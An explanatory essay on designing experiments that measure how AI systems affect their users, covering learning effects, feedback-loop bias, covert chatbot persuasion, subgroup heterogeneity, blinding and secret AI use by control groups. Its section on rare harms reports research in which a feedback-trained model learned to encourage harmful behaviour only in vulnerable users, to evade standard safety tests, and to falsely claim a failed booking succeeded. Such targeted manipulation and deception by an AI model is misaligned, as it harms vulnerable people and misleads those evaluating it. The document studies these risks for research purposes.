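The difference across either row is the immediate benefit of 10 points, and the difference down either column is the 6 points of learning. In real data, people who had learned from the assistant might no longer need much help. The top left score might then be 64, meaning the assistant added only 4 points for them. A plain crossover could not reveal this. However, the comparisons in this table are between different people, so they need a larger sample.

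### Separating the person's learning from the system's

When the system also adapts, comparing the first week with the last mixes the participant's learning with the system's. A writing assistant may produce better drafts because it has picked up a user's style or because the user has learned to give clearer instructions. To separate these effects, a researcher needs scores for all four combinations of a new or practised user with a generic or adapted system.

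In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins trained 15 people who had never used an exoskeleton to walk with powered ones on their ankles. Training took 72 minutes a day for five days. The researchers compared the energy participants used when walking with assistance and when walking in the same exoskeleton with the assistance turned off. The generic assistance pattern was an average from pilot tests on ten other people. For one of the three training groups, an algorithm kept customising the pattern. It tried each variation for two minutes, estimated the participant's energy use, ranked the variations and used the ranking to choose new ones.

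The reductions in energy use, with the after-training figures from the group whose customisation continued from day to day, were:

| | Generic assistance | Customised assistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New user | 10% | not measured |
| Practised user | 31% | 39% |

Poggensee and Collins attribute about half of the 39% to training (31 − 10 = 21 points) and about a quarter to customisation. The remaining quarter was present from the start. Across all three groups, people needed about 109 minutes of assisted walking to become experts, which is longer than most exoskeleton studies last. A study that tested only newcomers for half an hour would have missed most of the benefit.

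The size of the training effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Participants also took about 27 minutes to get used to the unpowered exoskeleton, which was the comparison condition. Their energy use in it may therefore have been unusually high on the first day, in which case the 10% is an overestimate and the gain from training is an underestimate.

Customisation added about 9 points for practised users, but the study didn't test it on new users, so its effect on them is unknown. If new users would have got 19% from a customised pattern, the effects of training and customisation add up, but if they would have got only 10%, customisation is useless until a person has trained. The latter is plausible, because the algorithm chose stronger and stronger assistance as people trained, and newcomers said that even the generic level felt too strong.

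A better generic pattern might have produced part of the 9-point gain, because the algorithm settled on nearly the same timing of peak assistance for everyone, later than in the generic pattern tested. Testing practised users with patterns customised for somebody else would help to show how much of the gain comes from personal customisation.

Fatigue was also a problem, because each day's tests followed the training. The researchers ran the test conditions in the order ABCDDCBA. Condition A came first and eighth, and B came second and seventh, so every condition had an average position of 4.5. A steady decline therefore affects all the conditions equally, but an uneven one could still bias the comparison. If only the first trial of the day was 8 points worse, condition A's average would look 4 points worse than the others.

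### Yoked controls

The group with continuing customisation reached expertise with the generic pattern in 131 minutes, while a group that trained only on the generic pattern took 218. Poggensee and Collins suggest that variation early in training helped people explore different ways of walking. But the difference could also have come from the customised group's longer time with assistance (540 minutes against 432), or from the algorithm steering their patterns towards ones that saved them energy. A third group, whose customisation started afresh each day, had even more variation and did worse than the others with the generic pattern, so variation alone doesn't guarantee faster learning.

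A yoked control can separate the effect of responsiveness from the effect of exposure. The researcher pairs each person who gets the adaptive system with a partner who gets a replay of the same sequence. In the exoskeleton study, the partner would have walked with the same patterns in the same order for the same number of minutes, but the partner's energy use would not have affected the choice of patterns. If the adaptive group still learned faster, the advantage would have to come from choosing patterns in response to the wearer.

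The same design works for a tutoring program that chooses practice problems, since a partner can receive the same problems in the same order. It doesn't work for a chatbot's replies, which would make no sense as answers to a different person's messages. Yoking can also make the adaptive system look better than it is, because a slow learner may get a sequence tuned to a fast one. That mismatch is a fair part of testing whether the system uses information about the individual, but a study of whether adaptation is worth building also needs a good fixed sequence for comparison.

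### Learning a system's bias

People can also learn a system's mistakes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people 100 groups of 12 faces each, with each group visible for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups. The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When it was trained on nearly perfect labels with the same slight bias, it reproduced the bias without increasing it.

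Fifty new people then did 150 trials alone and 300 with the classifier. On each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. The main outcome was their first answer, given before they saw the classifier's, so simply following its advice could not affect it. The share of these first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block with the classifier to 61.4% in the last.

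The 150 trials that people completed alone made the result easier to interpret. People started with a slight bias towards "more sad", which disappeared with practice. Practice therefore shifted answers in the opposite direction from the classifier, and most of that shift happened before the classifier appeared. In a comparison group that saw other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow. One further group saw the classifier's answers labelled as a person's, another saw a person's answers labelled as the classifier's, and both ended at about 55%. Both the content of the answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to have contributed.

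In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, and worked with an accurate, a biased and a noisy algorithm in counterbalanced order. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The biased one increased their rightward bias from 0.6 points to 2.7. When 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm, for five times as long, the bias reached 5.0 points. The extra time probably explains much of the difference, since the bias grew from block to block. But carryover could also have contributed, because people who kept a bias from one algorithm while working with the next would have made the algorithms' effects look more alike.

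Asking the participants would not have uncovered the problem. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence of the two was the same.

Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop, and the faces experiment tested two links in it, from people to classifier and from classifier to people. They did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so the experiment does not show how far the bias would grow over further rounds. Participants also saw the classifier's answers until the end, so it does not show how long the bias would last after those answers were removed.

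### Eight weeks against one conversation

A longer study can reach a very different conclusion from a single session. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday purposes. After a four-week introduction, they randomly assigned participants to one of three groups for eight weeks. For the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the participant's view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation during the final survey.

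Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This is partly because most participants rarely talked about anything relevant. In the covert condition, basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it. Assignment to that condition raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of assignment, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations for the people it reached, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered more openings to bring up basic income received over twice as many persuasive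 messages as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions changed no more. The passages about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The comparison favours the open conversation, because participants answered the survey immediately after it, while some had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. A smaller experiment during the introductory period indicates how fast such effects fade. Participants discussed social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, more than six times the covert effect. Washout is a poor remedy in studies of persuasion,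 because at this rate an effect would take more than 13 weeks to fall to a tenth of its original size.

The four-week introduction kept the chatbot's novelty from being confused with the effect of the treatment. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over those weeks, but because everyone went through the introduction, the study can't show whether familiarity made people easier to persuade. As part of the introduction, people who already used AI could give the new chatbot a summary written by their usual one, so that it started with some information about them. This is one way to test the combination of conditions missing from the exoskeleton study, at least for people who are new to a particular system but not to AI.

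The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of covert persuasion grew over time. But participants in that condition were somewhat more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, even though their trust hardly differed from the control group's. The small effect is reassuring about one restrained instruction on one topic, but it doesn't show what a chatbot could do if it argued harder or were trained to persuade.

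### Advice on half of the cases

When a person decides many cases, one case may also influence how they decide the next. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding whether to release people before trial saw an algorithm's risk score only in even-numbered cases. This design assumes that a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this assumption is doubtful because people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees scores only half the time may find it easier to ignore them altogether.

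In one of their models, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected is b + as, where s is the share of the judge's cases that come with a score. The constant b is the judge's starting willingness, and a measures how much exposure increases it. Let d be how much more often the algorithm recommends detention than the judge would order it alone. The effect of scores on the detention rate, once the judge has seen many cases, is then:

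scores in half of the cases: d × (b + a/2)

scores in all cases: d × (b + a)

The difference is ad/2. With b = 0.3, a = 0.4 and d = 0.2, scores would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points in a trial that randomised cases, but by 14 points if the court adopted them for everyone.

In a second model, judges have a limited capacity to act on warnings and respond less as they see more people labelled high-risk, so a trial with scores in half of the cases would instead exaggerate the effect of full adoption. In a third, judges lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes. Raji and Liu tested the models by simulating judges with data from the Wisconsin trial, so their results show how large the problem could be, but not how real judges behave.

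The Wisconsin researchers checked for spillover between cases and found no significant sign of it. But according to Raji and Liu, that test looked for effects of the order in which scores appeared and kept the share of cases with scores at one half, so it could not detect an effect of the share.

To estimate the effect of full adoption, researchers can assign some judges to receive scores in every case and others in none. Adding a group that receives them in half would show whether the effect depends on the share of cases with scores. Because this design randomises judges, it needs many judges as well as many cases. Giving each judge scores in alternate months would require fewer judges, but a judge who learns in January which defendants the algorithm rates as dangerous may still use that knowledge in February, when no scores are provided.

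## Differences between users

People already differ when they arrive at a study, and they also change during it. The four invented people in the earlier table of potential outcomes had different scores without the assistant, so their baseline skill varied. They also gained different amounts from the assistant, so the effect of the system varied too. Statisticians call a difference in effect between people or groups an interaction, which is unrelated to the interaction loop.

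### Why one measurement isn't enough

A pretest can measure baseline skill, but individual effects are much harder to measure. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagines a new treatment that works for 700 of 1,000 patients who each try it once. The treatment might always work for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or it might work 70% of the time for every patient. The data fit both explanations equally well, but a test to pick out the patients who respond would be useful only under the first.

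Giving each person both conditions once doesn't solve the problem. In another of Senn's examples, patients try two asthma drugs, and doctors count a difference of 200 ml in lung function as meaningful. Suppose the better drug adds exactly 250 ml for everyone, but each measurement varies randomly with a standard deviation of 100 ml. The difference between a patient's two measurements then has a standard deviation of √2 × 100 ≈ 141 ml, so 36% of patients will show a difference below 200 ml. A researcher might call them non-responders, although everyone benefits equally.

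A control group helps a little in telling whether an effect varies between people. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* uses a simulated trial to show that researchers who look only at treated patients can mistake ordinary variation for differences in response. If the treated group's outcomes are more spread out than the control group's, the effect probably varies. But the effect can also vary when the treated group's spread is equal or smaller. In the four-person table, for example, the assistant helped the weakest people most, which brought the scores closer together.

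### Repeating the crossover

The better solution is to take each person through both conditions several times. Suppose 24 of 32 patients show a meaningful difference in the first round of Senn's asthma trial, and 24 do so again in the second. The patients who respond in each round show which explanation is right:

| | If response is a fixed trait | If response is chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respond in both rounds | 24 | 18 |
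| Respond in the first round only | 0 | 6 |
| Respond in the second round only | 0 | 6 |
| Respond in neither round | 8 | 2 |

For scores, the difference between conditions for person i in round j is:

Dᵢⱼ = τ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here τ is the average effect, bᵢ is how far person i's effect is from that average, and eᵢⱼ is noise. With one round, a researcher can estimate only the total variance, σ²_b + σ²_e. With two rounds, the covariance between a person's two differences estimates σ²_b alone, because the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the next.

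Estimating a particular person's effect takes more rounds. If individual effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise in each round has a standard deviation of 15, it takes nine rounds to reduce the noise in a person's average to 5 points. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) notes that such designs generally need reversible effects. They are therefore better suited to testing an assistant that drafts routine emails than to testing a tutor, whose lessons carry over. Each round also needs new tasks, which adds noise.

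*Mastering variation* (2016) concludes that the common belief that response to medical treatment depends strongly on the patient lacks sound statistical evidence. There is more reason to expect a chatbot's effect to depend on the user, because people who write differently get different replies, but this can't be measured with only one session per person.

### The 16-fold rule

Comparing groups requires less of each participant, but it requires many more participants. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives a rule of thumb for the cost. Suppose N people take part, half of them with an assistant, and scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is the difference between two groups of N/2 people, so its standard error is:

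√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To find out whether the assistant helps novices more than experienced users, the researcher needs the averages of four groups of N/4 people. The standard error of the difference in effect is:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The difference in effect between two equal-sized groups of users has a standard error twice as large as that of the average effect. If the difference is also half the size of the average effect, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error, and detecting it takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

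Suppose σ is 25 points and the assistant adds 10 points on average. Detecting the average effect with 80% power takes 196 people. The number needed to detect the difference between novices and experienced users depends on its size:

| Effect for novices | Effect for experienced users | Difference | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 3,136 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 784 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 196 |

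Several readers objected that there is no reason to expect a typical interaction to be half the size of the main effect. Gelman's 2023 post explaining the rule treats this ratio as an assumption that researchers can change, and the second and third rows show the results of changing it. The doubled standard error doesn't depend on the ratio, but it does assume groups of equal size. If only 10% of participants were novices, the first row would require about 8,700 people.

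With 196 people, the chance of detecting the 5-point difference is only about 10%. A significant result would also be misleading, because an estimate must be at least 14 points to reach significance. On average, significant estimates in the right direction would be about 17 points, more than three times the true difference.

Most studies of AI's effect on human performance are too small for such comparisons. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. In the example above, a study of that size would have about a 55% chance of detecting the average effect and an 8% chance of detecting the 5-point difference.

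Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a common mistake that hides this problem. Researchers find a significant effect in one group but not in another, and conclude that the groups differ. Suppose novices gain 9 points and experienced users gain 6, each with a standard error of 4. Only the novices' gain is significant, but the difference between the groups is 3 points with a standard error of 5.7, so the data don't show that the groups differ.

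### Rare harms

An average can also look good when a system harms a few people badly. If a chatbot raises wellbeing scores by 5 points for 98% of users and lowers them by 50 points for the other 2%, the average change is 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 50 = +3.9 points. A larger study would estimate this average more precisely without revealing the harm.

A small study may not include anyone from the vulnerable 2%. The chance that 100 randomly chosen users include none of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%, and a researcher needs 149 people for a 95% chance of including at least one. Vulnerable people who do take part may not be harmed during the study. If the harm occurs in only 30% of their sessions, the chance of observing no cases among 100 people rises to 55%, and a 95% chance of observing at least one requires about 500 people. A single case would also be hard to interpret, because the same thing might have happened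 to that person without the chatbot.

Screening is usually more practical than recruiting thousands of people. Suppose 2% of people are vulnerable, and a questionnaire flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. A group of 100 flagged participants would then include about 14 vulnerable people instead of two. However, the questionnaire can only detect kinds of vulnerability that the researchers have thought of, and researchers who recruit vulnerable people have a greater duty to protect them.

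### When the system can tell users apart

Rare vulnerabilities matter more when a system adapts to individual users. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' approval. An honest reply pleases 90% of ordinary users but only 30% of a vulnerable minority, while a harmful reply pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of the minority. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the chatbot can't tell who they are, honest replies please 88.8% of users overall and harmful ones please 11.6%. Training will favour honesty unless more than 57% of users are vulnerable. But if the conversation shows who is vulnerable, the chatbot can raise its approval to 90% by giving harmful replies only to them. Ordinary users' preference for honest replies then no longer protects the minority, and a tester who behaves like an ordinary user will see only honest replies.

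*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training produces this behaviour. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users talked to it as if to a therapist about a harmful urge, such as drug use. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. Most simulated users had descriptions that implied they were independent, and they disliked being encouraged. The rest had descriptions that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement.

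Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while responding appropriately to everyone else. It could give opposite advice to two users whose messages were almost identical except for the description of their character. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting didn't depend on the word "gullible" or any particular cue.

Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) didn't detect the change. With 2% of users vulnerable, the model's scores were no different from before training. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm. In a separate setting, the model learned to tell users it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the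 trained model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

These experiments had no real users, and Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to reward harmful replies. The results therefore show that this kind of training can find and exploit a small group, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them. Williams and colleagues cite a related 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions. However, that study concerned errors that evaluators share, which a model can exploit without knowing anything about any individual evaluator.

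A tester can usefully send a system the same request attributed to users with different backgrounds and compare the replies. This needs no participants, but the tester has to guess which traits matter. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, because a general benchmark may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

### Groups that prefer different models

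Preferences also differ between larger groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models and said which was better. Prolific, which employs the researchers, recruited the participants in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics.

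A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so chance probably caused some of these shifts. But chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered most, because there were fewer age groups than political or ethnic groups, so each age group probably had more data.

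The cause is less clear, because people chose their own topics and different age groups may have asked for different things. Sending the same messages to both models made the comparison more controlled, but it limited how well users could respond to each model. If one model asks a question and the other gives an answer, the same reply won't suit both.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants rated replies from up to four models to their first message. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a version of Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Participants also discussed different topics, and older people were more likely to discuss travel and elections. But topics can't explain all the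 differences, because people also disagreed about replies to nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists.

In PRISM's most useful experiment for study design, Kirk and colleagues simulated a small panel choosing a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from the US sample, picked each panel's favourite model and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Smaller panels more often chose models that people liked less. Panels of 100 white participants tended to choose models with a higher average rating across the whole sample than representative panels of 100 did, but non-white participants were worse off with the white panels' choices. No model would satisfy everyone, since even the most popular one was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when they compared it with up to three others.

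### Skill with AI

Riedl and Weidmann found that skill with AI mattered in ChatBench. It may be a moderator, meaning a characteristic that changes the size of an effect, so a study could find a small benefit either because the system is of little use or because few participants know how to use it.

A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that safety studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. Suppose an assistant adds 2 points for beginners and 12 for skilled users. If 30% of people are skilled today, the average benefit is 5 points. If 80% are skilled in three years, it will be 10, even if the model doesn't change.

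This forecast assumes that future skilled users will benefit as much as current ones, who may be unusually enthusiastic or technically minded. Randomly assigning some participants to training would provide better evidence of how much skill itself changes the benefit.

### Testing whether a system has personalised

An adaptive system can also appear to have found individual differences when it has only responded to noise. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this using HeartSteps, an app for people with high blood pressure. The app's algorithm decided five times a day whether to suggest activity, and it learned separately for each user rather than pooling data across users.

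For some users, the algorithm's forecasts favoured sending a suggestion nearly every day. This pattern could arise by chance rather than learning, because consecutive forecasts rely on much of the same data and a few lucky days early on could affect them for weeks. Ghosh and colleagues counted a user as potentially personalised if the forecasts favoured sending on at least 90% of days or at most 10%. Of 63 users with enough data, 18 qualified.

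The test estimates how many users would qualify if suggestions had no effect. The researchers fitted a model to each user's step counts, set the effect of suggestions to zero, and reran the algorithm from the beginning 500 times per user, with new random choices each time. In about 20% of the reruns, the number of qualifying users was more extreme than 18, so the total alone was weak evidence of personalisation.

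Counting the two directions separately gave a clearer result. In the real trial, the forecasts consistently favoured sending for 17 of the 18 users, and none of the 500 reruns had that many such users. In the reruns, the forecasts consistently opposed sending for more users than in the real trial, which is why the combined total had looked ordinary. Ghosh and colleagues also compared each of the 18 users with that user's own reruns, and found that 13 of the patterns were unlikely to be due to chance, while the other five easily could have been.

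They used the same method to test whether the algorithm had learned when to send suggestions. For 39 of 60 users, the forecasts consistently depended on how much the person's activity at that time of day had varied over the past week, far more users than in any rerun. The design team had also expected engagement with the app to matter, but the forecasts consistently depended on it for only four of 43 users, fewer than in the reruns.

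The test depends on the fitted model of step counts, and it doesn't show that personalisation made people more active. A rule that sent suggestions to everyone might have worked just as well for the 17 users, so researchers still need to compare the algorithm with a good fixed rule.

### Estimates for small groups

Stratified recruitment sets a quota for each group so that small groups provide enough data. Suppose three groups make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about 100 from the smallest group, while equal quotas would include about 333. The researcher then weights the results by population share to estimate the overall average. The unequal weights make this estimate only as precise as one from a random sample of about 725 people. HUMAINE used balanced groups and census weights. Stratification works only for traits that researchers can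 measure before the study, such as age, skill or, in oversight experiments, a judge's prior beliefs.

When a group is still small, a shrinkage estimate combines its result with everyone else's:

estimate = w × group result + (1 − w) × overall result, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true effects between groups and s is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose a system raises scores by 8 points overall but appears to lower them by 4 in a group of 25 people. If s is 10 and τ is 5, w is 0.2 and the shrinkage estimate is a gain of 5.6 points. If the same result came from 400 people, s would fall to 2.5, w would rise to 0.8 and the estimate would be a loss of 1.6 points.

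Shrinkage reduces error on average, but it can hide real harm to a small group, so the researcher should also report the group's own result and its uncertainty. HUMAINE's model applies shrinkage to age, ethnicity and politics, then adds the three adjustments together, so it would also miss a preference found only in a combined group such as older Hispanic Republicans.

Reporting the result for the worst-off group keeps a good average from hiding it, but the lowest of many estimates is usually too low. If the true gain is 8 points in each of ten groups and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest estimate will average only 0.3 points. Searching many comparisons for significant differences can also produce false positives. If 20 independent comparisons have no true differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

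Apparent differences between groups can mislead, as a heart drug trial described by Senn shows. The drug reduced deaths from 9.8% to 7.2% across 31 centres, but in ten centres more patients died with the drug than with a placebo. Researchers compared those ten with the other 21, found a significant difference and suggested that the drug might harm some kinds of patients. But they had grouped the centres by their results, which guaranteed a difference. Senn and a colleague reanalysed the data and found no variation between centres beyond chance. Chance alone would have reversed the result in about ten centres.

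The usual remedy is to choose a few groups in advance, test the differences between them directly and report every comparison. But safety researchers shouldn't ignore an unexpected sign of harm just because they hadn't planned to look for it. In the shrinkage example, the apparent loss among 25 people is too uncertain to show that the system harms them, but it would be a good reason to recruit several hundred new people from that group and test the system again.

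## Control groups, expectations and a treatment that changes

People also behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. In a 1962 article, the psychologist Martin Orne described looking for a task so pointless that participants would abandon it. He gave them about 2,000 sheets of random numbers, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working until he came back. After five and a half hours they were still working, and the experimenter gave up. When participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, they still went on for several hours and tended to assume the study was testing their endurance.

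Orne thought participants try to work out what a study is for and be useful to it. He called the cues they rely on demand characteristics. In a trial of an AI system, the chat window is an obvious cue. People who get one can guess that the researchers hope it will help, and people who get a blank text box can guess that they are the comparison group.

Psychologists have several safeguards against problems like this, but most of them suit a treatment that participants can't distinguish from no treatment and can't get outside the study, and that doesn't change. A chatbot usually meets none of these conditions.

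### What people expect from AI

An expectancy effect is a change in behaviour caused by what a participant believes about the treatment. Researchers can measure it by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, did this in two word-puzzle experiments with 369 and 100 people. Believing they had AI help raised people's expectations of their own performance, and those expectations stayed high afterwards. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this is weak evidence that the belief helped, because people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect to do well.

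Participants' expectations of an AI system can be hard to lower. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants sorted letters with a sham AI that the researchers described as either improving or worsening performance. Under both descriptions, participants had high expectations and did slightly better with the sham AI. A replication confirmed that the negative description didn't reduce expectations. Researchers therefore can't assume that describing a system modestly will lower participants' expectations of it.

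*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), a more recent experiment, found no detectable effect on performance. The researchers had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one condition, they presented the software as using a predictive AI to correct the cursor, and staged a small connection error to make this believable. In another, participants rested their left hand on a fake sensor that supposedly let an AI respond to their pulse and sweat. Participants expected to do better in both conditions than with the plain mouse, but their speed, errors, perceived workload and usability ratings didn't differ detectably. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Using a mouse is also so familiar that believing an AI was helping may have had little room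 to improve performance.

Von Felten and colleagues note that earlier results are mixed too. Some studies of sham AI found faster reactions, while others found no change in errors. A researcher running a trial with a real AI therefore can't look up a standard expectancy effect and subtract it.

### Blinding and placebos

Blinding keeps people from knowing who is in which condition, so that their expectations can't differ. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that blinding participants in AI trials is often impossible, because the interaction is the treatment. Control participants may also react to missing out on the assistant, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists two reactions that bias the measured effect in opposite directions. If an assistant really adds 10 points and discouraged controls score 3 points lower than they otherwise would,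 the trial will show a gain of 13. If the controls instead work harder to prove that they don't need the assistant, and score 3 points higher, the trial will show a gain of 7.

Researchers can still blind the people who grade and analyse the results. The guidelines recommend removing identifying information, shuffling the outputs and using graders with no other role in the study. Graders may recognise AI-written text by its style, so researchers should also ask them to guess the condition. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

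Participants can be blind in a comparison of two AI systems if the interface hides the systems' names. Such a comparison is also the most practical replacement for a placebo. A fake mouse enhancement can fool people for an hour, but they will notice from the first reply that a chatbot gives no help. The guidelines suggest a placeholder interface with the AI features switched off, which equalises the layout but not participants' expectations. Giving the control group an older or weaker system under the same description comes closer to equalising both, but it changes the estimand from the access effect to the policy effect.

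Researchers can also vary what people believe separately from what they get. In a hypothetical trial, half the participants use a new model and half an old one, and within each half, the researcher tells some people that their model is new and others that it is old:

| Average score | Told "new model" | Told "old model" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Got the new model | 74 | 71 |
| Got the old model | 66 | 63 |

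The model adds 8 points and the description adds 3. If the researcher told everyone the truth, they would compare 74 with 63 and attribute all 11 points to the new model. Glickman and Sharot used a similar idea when they swapped labels, presenting a classifier's answers as a person's and the reverse. The method requires deception, so the researcher needs ethical approval and has to tell participants the truth afterwards.

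Removing the expectancy effect isn't always right. When a company gives its staff an assistant, they also get whatever confidence comes with it, so the 11-point figure may be the better forecast for the company. A claim about the model's capability should use the 8-point figure.

Orne proposed another check that needs no deception. The researcher describes the experiment to people who are similar to the participants but won't take part, and asks how they think participants will behave. If these people predict the actual result, the participants could have guessed it too, so demand characteristics remain a possible explanation.

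### Instructions, checks, incentives and preregistration

Standard instructions stop experimenters from treating the groups differently. In AI trials they work for everything except the conversation with the AI, which will differ even between people given identical instructions. The main risk is that an enthusiastic researcher will give the AI group a better briefing when introducing the tool than the control group receives, so that the trial measures the combined effect of the AI and the briefing. A recorded briefing of equal length for each group prevents this, and saved transcripts show how the conversations differed.

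A manipulation check tests whether the treatment created the conditions it was meant to create. In the mouse experiment, the question about expectations showed that they had risen, so a failed deception can't explain why performance stayed the same. In an AI trial, the usual check is whether the treatment group used the system and the control group didn't, and activity logs are more reliable than memory for this. The guidelines suggest defining compliance in advance, for instance as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. Dropping everyone below that line would bring back the problem of selecting people by something that happened after assignment.

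Bonuses for correct answers discourage carelessness, but in an AI trial they also give control participants a reason to cheat by opening a chatbot in another tab. Several of the practitioners preferred to reward people for following the rules instead of relying only on surveillance.

Researchers can preregister an AI trial in almost the same way as any other trial, by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. This protects against choosing the most flattering result afterwards from many outcomes and subgroups. The plan for an AI trial should also specify what counts as AI use and what the researchers will do if the model changes.

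### Control participants who use AI anyway

Patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug, but almost anyone can use a chatbot. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating than in medicine, especially when the control group has internet access.

Suppose an assistant raises scores by 10 points, but 30% of the control group secretly use one with the same benefit. The measured difference falls to 7 points, and detecting it takes about twice as many people, because (10/7)² ≈ 2.

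The practitioners' remedies include monitoring the control group, lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites on the network, and keeping the groups apart by schedule or location. They also suggest an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay, so that researchers can exclude their data.

The amnesty is a good idea, but excluding cheaters' data can do more harm than the cheating. Suppose half of 100 control participants would score 40 without AI and half would score 80, for an average of 60. If 30 of the weaker half cheat and the researcher removes them, the other 70 average about 69. An assistant that adds 10 points brings the treatment group's average to 70, so it appears to add only about 1.

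It's better to keep everyone in the group they were assigned to and report the 7-point difference. The researcher can then divide it by the difference in use between the groups (100% − 30% = 70%) to recover the 10-point effect. This assumes that assignment affects scores only through use of the AI, and that people who cheat benefit as much as anyone else. The researcher can get the 30% figure by offering participants a genuine amnesty for admitting they used the AI. The guidelines likewise make the comparison by assignment the main analysis and the adjustment for use a secondary one.

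Secret AI use also damages online studies that don't involve giving people AI. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. Chatbots have since become much better and more common. If a study collects human preferences to train a system, a participant who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits the chatbot's choice as their own. Screening for careless participants may not catch this, because AI-written answers can look unusually careful.

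Blocking copy and paste slows cheating, but it also changes how honest participants write, as it probably did in ChatBench. Typing logs and screen recordings are more informative but more intrusive. A researcher can also give the same tasks to a small supervised group. If the online participants write much longer and more uniform answers than the supervised ones, many of them may have used AI.

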